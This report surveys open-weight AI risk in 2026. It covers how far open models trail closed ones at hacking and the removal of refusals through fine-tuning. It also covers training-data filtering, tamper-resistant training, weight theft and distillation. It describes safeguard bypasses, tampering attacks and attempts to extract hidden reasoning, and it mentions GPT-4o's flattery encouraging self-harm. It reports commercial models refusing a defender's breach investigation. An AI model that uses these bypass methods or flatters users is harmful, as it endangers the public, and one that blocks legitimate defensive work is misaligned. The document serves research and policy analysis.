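Z.ai presumably improved other things between the two versions, so the practice may not explain the whole gain. It also has the resources of a leading laboratory, which the attacker in OpenAI's study lacked. Even so, the jump is a strong reason not to generalise from the gpt-oss cybersecurity arm, in which training on a few hundred puzzles in 2025 added almost nothing to the model's skill. A year later, further training on an existing base greatly increased another model's skill at the same kind of work.

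### Where open-weight models stand now

The comparison with o3 in OpenAI's study is also out of date, and finding that a model published today falls below o3 would reveal little about its risk. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5, using newer versions of the tests it had run on gpt-oss. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to outperform every human expert who had taken the virology test.

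The lag between open-weight and closed models varies with the skill tested. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures it using 70 separate hacking tasks and attacks on simulated networks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measures it for general ability as well as hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

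| What was measured | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Best models since January 2026 | Frontier models | 4 months on average |
| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |
| Hacking ability overall (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| Separate hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
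| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Hacking index (Barry) | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap on hacking had narrowed by the summer. It warned that the narrowing might not last, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in April. An open-weight model caught up quickly on at least one skill. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own. In 410 attempts to exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, according to Vonk's account of the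 analysis.

On Barry's index, GLM-5.3 is further behind, level with closed models from before Mythos Preview. The two results are compatible if the model is unusually good at writing exploits but weaker at other parts of an attack. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, though this was the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

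Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours a more cautious approach to open models, so its alarm deserves some scrutiny. But the Japanese institute and Irregular also measured a large advance, and Epoch AI demonstrated a practical use. Mozilla publishes fixes to the Firefox browser's code before users can install them in an update. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into attacks that need only one click from the user, for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each.

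Low prices also make the 367 attempts in OpenAI's estimate less of a deterrent. At advertised prices, AISI's longest runs on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. At those rates, 367 runs would cost about $31,000 with Opus and less than $450 with DeepSeek.

Most of these tests used models as their developers published them. AISI did no special tuning and says that it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its refusals removed. The model rejected most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to develop an exploit when the request had no malicious framing, so removing its refusals might change the hacking results little. Removing them could matter more in biology, where the model declined some questions. CAISI therefore describes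 its misuse results as a lower bound. OpenAI tried to estimate an upper bound in its 2025 study, so the two kinds of result are not directly comparable.

The measured lag may also overstate how much more useful closed models are to a criminal. CAISI switched off the closed models' external filters to measure their full ability, but customers cannot do that. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and failed against Claude with its safeguards on. If the filters on closed models stop a criminal, the best open-weight model may already be the strongest tool available to them.

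There is less evidence on biology. The Kimi K2.5 team found that the model had similar abilities to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in fields with both beneficial and harmful uses, but refused far fewer requests related to weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology in July 2025, shortly before it released gpt-oss. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as they do in general, they have probably reached that level since. However, AISI warns against drawing such inferences from its hacking results, and a direct test of a maliciously fine-tuned 2026 model would be much better evidence.

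### When small marginal risks add up

The marginal-risk argument for releasing a model is limited but sound, since withholding a model doesn't stop anyone who can already download an equally capable one. A Lawfare commentary extends this reasoning to closed models. It calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on securing computer systems.

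Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can build up. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 20 on a test of dangerous skill, serious danger begins at 50, and each developer allows itself to exceed the best existing model by three points. Ten releases would then reach the danger level. That might not take long, since at least seven Chinese developers alone now publish strong open-weight models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security.

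In the summer of 2026, AI models' cyber capabilities grew substantially over about ten weeks, although Moonshot AI and Z.ai could each have presented their new model as a moderate step beyond the previous release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) compared models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, reached step 11 on average. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July, reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten tries, but it did not achieve the most serious kind of browser exploit in any of 41 tasks. By the end of August, anyone could download Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Anthropic found could build complete browser exploits.

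Wallace and colleagues anticipated this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well. A fixed threshold helps only if developers test maliciously fine-tuned versions of their models against it. Otherwise a model could pass because of refusals that someone can remove for about $1,000.

A developer that counts only the marginal harm of releasing a model should also count only the marginal benefit. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders, and the company used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic who replies that attackers adapt faster than institutions such as hospitals. Whether or not they do, a defender who can already download GLM-5.2 gains only the added capability when a slightly better model is released.

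On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This counts against predictions of immediate catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about ordinary misuse, because developers cannot read the logs of a model running on an attacker's own machine, and investigators who recover malware often cannot tell which model helped write it.

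## Safeguards for models anyone can download

After a developer publishes a model's weights, protection against misuse has to come from choices the developer made before release or from people who control other things a misuser needs, such as download sites, rented computers or synthetic DNA.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Refusals are easy to remove because the dangerous knowledge is still in the model's weights. A developer can instead delete dangerous material from the pretraining text, so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea by training several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from scratch.

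The team built a list of warning terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, meaning work that can serve both medicine and weapons. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms. The most strictly filtered model was trained without any of the flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the pretraining set. For a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the data for the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

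O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always picking the longest option correctly answered 46% of the original questions, so the researchers discarded those that other models could answer from the options alone. When the filtered models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their knowledge of unrelated subjects showed no measurable decline.

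The researchers then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on the dual-use documents. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that a model processes. This was more than ten times as much training as models protected only after pretraining could withstand.

The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so computing costs would stop almost nobody. O'Brien and colleagues think a shortage of good training data is a more likely obstacle. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 preparing the documents and questions they used, and truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble. The shortage would hinder a small group more than a state with its own weapons scientists, and it would no longer be an obstacle for anyone if a suitable dataset leaked.

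Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing facts at the time of use. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with the question. The researchers prevented this by adding circuit breaking, a defence that retrains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous topics. But no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

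It is unclear how much this limit matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can easily find the right paper could read it without a model. But models now search the web themselves, and in OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, a web browser accounted for part of the improvement in biology. Casper and colleagues suggest that a model that lacks knowledge of a field may search it less well, as a human novice would, but they know of no direct test on large models.

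Estimates of how long filtering lasts also depend heavily on the measure. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. For a model with about a billion parameters, 100,000 tokens were enough. A model probably picks up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts, so this does not refute *Deep Ignorance*, which used larger models and tested them with questions. But it does mean that 300 million tokens should not be treated as a general figure for how much retraining a filtered model can resist.

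Glarou and Jaggi also tried to strengthen filtering by adding one step after every 50 ordinary training steps that made the model worse at predicting some of the deleted medical documents. They compared this suppression with unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining, and with a finer filter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes this filter, which removes individual tokens from a document so the harmless rest can still be used for training. The table shows how many medical tokens it took to undo each method.

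| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 390,000 | 2.1 million |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, which is promising because the leading downloadable models are hundreds of times larger than these. Even so, 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in biological models. Deleting viral proteins from the training data made these models worse at tasks involving viruses but not at other tasks, and the effect was harder to undo in larger models.

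Any filter on training data will miss some dangerous documents and delete some useful ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that is less affected by such mistakes. Training steers the unwanted knowledge into a reserved group of parameters, which the developer then erases. In a test on Wikipedia text, this removed knowledge of biology and did less damage to other knowledge than filtering did.

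All of these methods work much better against some harms than others. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can durably remove knowledge of whole scientific fields but does little about general behaviour such as toxic language or willingness to comply. A convincing scam message, for example, requires no rare facts that filtering could remove. It is also unclear whether filtering can remove the knowledge that hackers need without also removing what defenders need, since both depend on understanding the same software flaws. This is a serious gap, because the best evidence of danger from current open-weight models, including the tests of GLM-5.3, concerns hacking.

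Developers rarely describe their filters in enough detail for others to judge them. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025. Six mentioned curating data for safety, but some of those meant fine-tuning data, not pretraining data. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that it reused a filter from an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove hazardous biological knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's worst-case study as evidence that this filter was ineffective, which suggests that a filter's details matter a great deal.

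### Training meant to resist tampering

Developers have to filter training data before they train a model. If they find a dangerous ability in a finished model, they would rather train it out than start again, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make that change hard to reverse.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen of these defences. Most try to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress. A few set a trap instead, so that harmful fine-tuning also wrecks the model's general ability and leaves the attacker with something useless. Several defences of both types rehearse the attack in advance by training the model to minimise

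*A*(θ) + λ*R*(θ′)

where θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the weights after a short simulated attack. *A* measures how far the released model falls short of being safe and useful. *R* is a penalty for whatever the developer wants to avoid after an attack, such as compliance with harmful requests, and λ sets how heavily that penalty counts.

The developer must choose the length of the simulated attack before release, but a real attacker can keep training. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each model on 9,000 harmful questions and answers, going through the set three times. In all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. But one defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general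 ability.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker a choice of methods as well. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, and searched for the most effective settings in each case. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability. At least one attack succeeded on every model, with harmfulness above 0.74 on the same scale. The defence that reduced worst-case harmfulness by 0.12 also lowered the model's score on the general test from 0.45 to about 0.18, even before any attack. Most of these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

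Unlearning has done no better. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tried to remove harmless facts and skills from public models. Two models trained to conceal geography refused all 159 direct questions, such as what Canada's capital is. But when the researchers asked about candidate cities one at a time, and the right city was among them, the models favoured it 91% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers weakened a model's skill in the programming language Perl without noticeably harming its skill in other languages. Eight training examples restored at least half of the lost skill. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today" (a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release).

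According to a review by Casper and colleagues, the best defences have resisted several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in outside tests. Developers often report that their defences resist thousands, but even that many steps might take an attacker only a few minutes and cost only tens of dollars.

Tamper-resistant training may still be worthwhile against accidental loss of safeguards. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful, a carefully tuned defence reduced one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. A business might train a model in a similar way by mistake, but someone trying to remove the safeguards would use more harmful data and train for longer.

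### Staged and partial release

A developer can also widen access gradually and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 this way, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work with the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. Selected security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.ai then offered wider access through an API and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations.

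Staging a release lets a developer find problems while it can still act on them, and gives defenders a head start. It reduces the final risk only if the developer is willing to stop the release. Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3, citing dual-use risks, but still published the weights.

Tse and colleagues propose that developers release a model in full only if even a maliciously altered version would pose an acceptable risk. Developers would limit access to a riskier model, for example to vetted researchers, and suspend the release of any model that crossed a red line. Nobody can add safeguards after the weights are out, so the threshold for dangerous ability should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. Tse and colleagues expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model. This is the main weakness of a voluntary rule, because if several developers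 have similar models, the least cautious one decides what everyone can download.

A developer can also permanently keep part of the model on its own servers while the rest runs on the user's machine. This split deployment lets the developer cut off a user, but the two parts have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. Developers could instead release an encrypted model that works only with their cooperation. Casper and colleagues report that current methods for this can handle tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion.

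### Tracing altered copies

Tracing could help a website find altered versions of a dangerous model or help investigators learn which model a criminal used, but it cannot prevent misuse. One approach is a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies a model or its output. Some watermarks are added by the software that generates the text, and a user can switch them off. Others are part of the model's weights and are harder to remove. According to Casper and colleagues, even ordinary changes to a model, such as fine-tuning it, compressing it or merging it with another, can make current watermarks in its output undetectable.

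Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to test whether one descends from the other. One comparison takes little compute, but mapping all the models on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and existing methods cannot yet handle models that merge several ancestors. Investigators also need a copy of the altered model, which they won't have if a criminal keeps it on a private machine.

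Cryptography might eventually let developers prove how they trained a model, including that they left out certain harmful data. Outsiders would then not have to trust a developer's claims about filtering. Producing such proofs for large models still takes far too much computing power.

### Hosting sites and cloud providers

A hosting site that deletes altered copies of a model can keep them from many people who could not make their own. Casper and colleagues report that platforms like Hugging Face struggle to do this reliably, partly because users may upload thousands of new models in a day.

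Cloud providers have some influence over the use of the largest models. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of hardware and expertise. A provider could check the identity of customers who rent that much hardware and close the accounts of those it catches breaking the law. But it would struggle to recognise misuse without inspecting data that customers expect to keep private. Providers have much less control over smaller models. OpenAI designed the larger gpt-oss model to fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip and the smaller one to run on as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have.

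*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Hardware is a more plausible chokepoint than the weights, since a government can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than it can stop people copying a file.

### Defences that work whatever the model

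Some attacks include a step that defenders can block without knowing which model helped plan the attack. A company that makes synthetic DNA can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who placed it. Tse and colleagues count mandatory screening among the measures that allow a society to tolerate more capable open-weight models. Screening works equally well against someone using a stolen model or an expert using no AI. But it has to cover every supplier, because a buyer will look for one that doesn't screen. It can also miss a harmful sequence unlike any on the list, and it doesn't help against attacks that don't involve ordering DNA.

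In cybersecurity, the most useful defence of this kind is to fix flaws faster. The delay between publishing a fix and installing it let GLM-5.3 turn Firefox fixes into attacks, and shortening that delay would help against every model, open or closed. Defenders can also use closed models to find and repair flaws before open-weight models catch up. Repairs only protect the machines that receive them, so equipment that nobody updates stays vulnerable.

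### The dispute over open release

Much of the research on safeguards depends on open weights. Hossain and colleagues could tamper with the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models because the developers had published the weights. Outsiders need the company's permission to study a closed model this way. Open release also lets a hospital use a model while keeping patient records on its own machines, or a small team adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. More firms can compete when they don't have to train a model from scratch. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting.

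Open models may also help defenders whose requests closed models refuse. *開放權重之爭* (knightmare, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post from Taiwan, gives a second-hand account of why Hugging Face used a Z.ai model during its breach. The safeguards on commercial models reportedly could not distinguish the company's investigation from an attack.

The main argument against open release is that developers cannot recall a model or monitor its use once people have downloaded it. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done the same for people who had downloaded gpt-oss. The developer of a downloaded model also cannot compile a record of misuse like the one Anthropic has published for Claude, so other potential victims get less warning. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers may be able to use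 an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Companies tend to take the position on open models that suits their business. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) places Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models, among those who favour keeping frontier models closed. Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who runs a model, opposes this, as do Meta and Hugging Face. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence, but do not make either side wrong.

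Better evidence could settle several of the disagreements, including how much harm open weights add. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but advised the government to prepare to monitor the models and act if necessary. Open-weight models have since become much better at hacking, although by early October 2026 nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Researchers could also measure whether defenders patch systems faster than attackers exploit them, and whether filtering withstands a well-funded attack on a current-generation model.

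People also disagree about what restrictions in one country would achieve. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the United States to develop safer ones. A ban on American releases would leave the Chinese models available. Whether safer American models would do much better than a ban depends on who downloads them. A business might prefer a model with durable safeguards, but a criminal would choose whichever is easiest to misuse.

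Evidence alone cannot settle how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting to keep control of powerful AI from being limited to a few companies and governments, or who should decide. A single developer can release a model that cannot be recalled and expose people everywhere to the consequences.

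## Weight theft and distillation of closed models

A developer that never publishes a model's weights can still lose control of the model's abilities. An intruder or a dishonest employee may copy the weights, which gives them the entire model at once. A rival company may also send millions of questions to the public service and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it gives the rival some of the model's abilities after much further training.

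### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the expense of building it. In a study of how developers could protect their weights, RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone rebuilding such a model would also need the training data and the developer's unpublished methods.

To run the stolen model, a thief needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers of calculation fit together. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Many employees know the architecture, an engineer can memorise it, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights themselves. Neither requirement would delay a government for long, though a small criminal group might struggle to find enough hardware for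 the largest models.

A thief may also be able to choose which version to steal. Developers hold unreleased models, as well as helpful-only versions that would comply with harmful requests without fine-tuning. If the thief took an ordinary version, removing its refusals might cost as little as it did with GLM-5.3.

A stolen model may give a criminal an advantage over free downloads for only months, because the best open-weight models trail closed ones by so little. A state has more to gain, because its agencies could use a model that nobody knows they have and search it for weaknesses without the developer seeing their requests.

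RAND counts one clear case of a leading model leaking irretrievably and a second, more debatable one. Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, after the company shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed another leak, which he blamed on an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's own systems.

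### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades a developer's security by the strongest attacker the developer could probably keep away from its model weights. The scale covers both physical and digital routes, so a developer with excellent software security but an unguarded server room would score badly.

| Level | Attacker the developer can probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
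| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies on routine operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their highest-priority operations | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

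The same agency can be the attacker at both of the top two security levels. A developer at SL4 might hold off a foreign intelligence service for years, then lose its weights once that service's government made stealing them a top priority.

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and national security officials. The levels therefore reflect professional judgement about what would stop each attacker, and nobody has checked them against a record of attempted thefts. The right level for a model depends on what it can do and whether people can get similar abilities elsewhere, and RAND doesn't argue that every model needs SL5.

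In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take around five years to develop and install.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither fully reaches SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the story.

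Anthropic objects that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the exact rating, since outsiders may overlook some of a company's controls and some of its gaps. But Anthropic itself concedes the warning about states. In its August 2026 risk report, the company puts sophisticated insiders and state hackers who chain together previously unknown flaws outside the scope of its protections. It adds that no frontier developer can currently stop them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog. The remaining disagreement is about whether the companies could reliably stop a well-organised criminal group or an insider.

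Part of that disagreement may come from the similar names of Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3. Anthropic applied ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. The standard's security measures were meant to protect the weights from attackers who don't work for states. That same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control, as Anthropic (2026) records in its history of changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

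Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies' spending on security doesn't match their warnings about risk, and that they should have to do more. Anthropic, explaining a rewrite of its policy in February 2026, wrote that a single company would probably find it difficult or impossible to achieve high robustness against misuse by states. Both could be right, since a company may need government help to reach SL5 but should still reach at least SL3.

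Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent. According to ai.rud.is, its reasons include the computing capacity it keeps adding from providers whose security varies, and the speed at which AI is improving attackers' skills. In September 2026, people in a bug-hunting programme used Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026). Breaking into a chat service is very different from copying the weights behind it, but some of the same skills would help with both. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies have started recruiting from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies.

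AI companies have secrets worth stealing besides their models' weights. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to current encryption. A thief could steal such a discovery by taking a file far smaller than a model, and RAND's scale does not measure how well companies protect these discoveries.

### Protecting the weights, and the cost to research

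RAND's urgent recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Every copy is another target, and the LLaMA and Mistral leaks both began with copies held outside the companies that made the models. But a company with customers around the world needs its model in many data centres. Researchers also lose time if they can't put a copy on whichever machines are free.

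Most work with a model doesn't require reading the weight files. A company can therefore give its researchers tools that run or train the model but don't let them copy its weights. The restriction causes little inconvenience when the tools already do what a researcher wants. A researcher who studies the model's internal calculations may need to read the weights more directly, and would then have to ask for an exception or wait for an engineer to extend the tools.

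**Two-person approval** applies when someone does need access. In plans published in 2024, Anthropic proposed to end standing access to the weights. An employee would instead have to use a hardware security key, give a reason and get a colleague's approval, and the access would be temporary. A stolen password alone would then not be enough to reach the weights. Employees would have to wait for approval, which is a particular problem for an engineer trying to fix a fault at night. The check is weaker if colleagues approve dozens of requests a day without reading them, and it fails if two insiders work together.

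Limiting outgoing data can slow weight theft considerably because the weights are so large. Copying a closed model the size of Kimi K3, about 1.56 terabytes, would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second it would take 14 days, giving security staff a much better chance of noticing.

Such a limit need not affect customers. A server that writes 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out only 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, the same theft would take well over a year. A patient thief could still compress the weights or spread the copying across many servers, and a limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. Staff would also need an exception each time they sent weights to a new data centre or moved large sets of experimental data.

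Hardware can protect the weights while the model is running. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, which even the machine's administrator cannot read. RAND considers this harder to introduce than its other urgent measures, though it found strong support in industry. Engineers have to adapt their software, and faults are harder to trace when they cannot inspect the machine's memory. For the longer term, RAND suggests special hardware that would run a model and return its answers but never release the weights, similar to the sealed devices banks use to guard cryptographic keys.

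The strictest measure is to train and study models on a network with no outside connection. Researchers could not download software or test an AI agent on the live internet, and customers could not use the model. Complete isolation therefore suits an unreleased model much better than a commercial product.

Anthropic's August 2026 report lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. The company redacted its caveats on six of the ten and did not say which six. Publishing the weak points would help thieves, but the redactions also prevent outsiders from judging how well the controls work. Independent assessors with access to the company's systems could judge this, and their findings would also answer Anthropic's objection to RAND's rating.

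If only one company adopts all of these measures, it will probably work more slowly than its rivals. This is the best argument for Neuberger's view that governments should require stronger security, since a rule that applied to every leading company would remove much of that disadvantage. Companies under the rule would still be at a disadvantage to those in countries without one.

### How distillation works

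Distillation trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to many questions, so that the student learns to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. Distilling another company's closed model requires no break-in, because the developer itself sends out the answers.

Suppose the teacher answers a question *x* with the tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on up to *y*ₙ. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

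−[log *q*(*y*₁ | *x*) + log *q*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log *q*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

where *q* is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the question and the earlier tokens. This is the same measure of error that developers use in ordinary fine-tuning, with the teacher's answers as the examples.

A company distilling its own model can see the probability *p*(*v*) that the teacher gave to every possible token at each step. It can train the student to match them all by reducing −Σ *p*(*v*) log *q*(*v*), where *q*(*v*) is the student's probability for the same token. If the teacher gave one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, the student can learn both figures from a single example. A rival using the public service generally sees only the token the teacher chose, and would need many answers to estimate the same probabilities.

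The teacher's reasoning is often the most valuable material. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and those steps show a student how to approach a problem, which the final answer may not. Developers therefore hide or condense the reasoning, and distillers look for ways to recover it. According to Anthropic, one company tested more than 12,000 requests on Claude, each using a different technique. Nearly all failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

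### The accusations against Chinese developers

In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI gave details in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They regard distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained this way.

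The advisory's dates for DeepSeek's use of two models cannot be right. The agencies write that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1's release. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI allegedly copied, although OpenAI had made it available for anyone to download.

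Anthropic has separate evidence for the main accusation from its own service, so these mistakes do not refute it. Between February and August 2026 the company found campaigns by seven Chinese developers, five of which also appear in the agencies' advisory. It published the number of exchanges for five of the seven, counting one request and the model's response as an exchange.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
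|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they are a poor way to rank the companies. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, roughly half of Alibaba's average if Alibaba was active throughout the three months. Not every exchange became training data. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Some of Moonshot AI's exchanges came from customers who thought they were using its Kimi models. Moonshot AI secretly passed their requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

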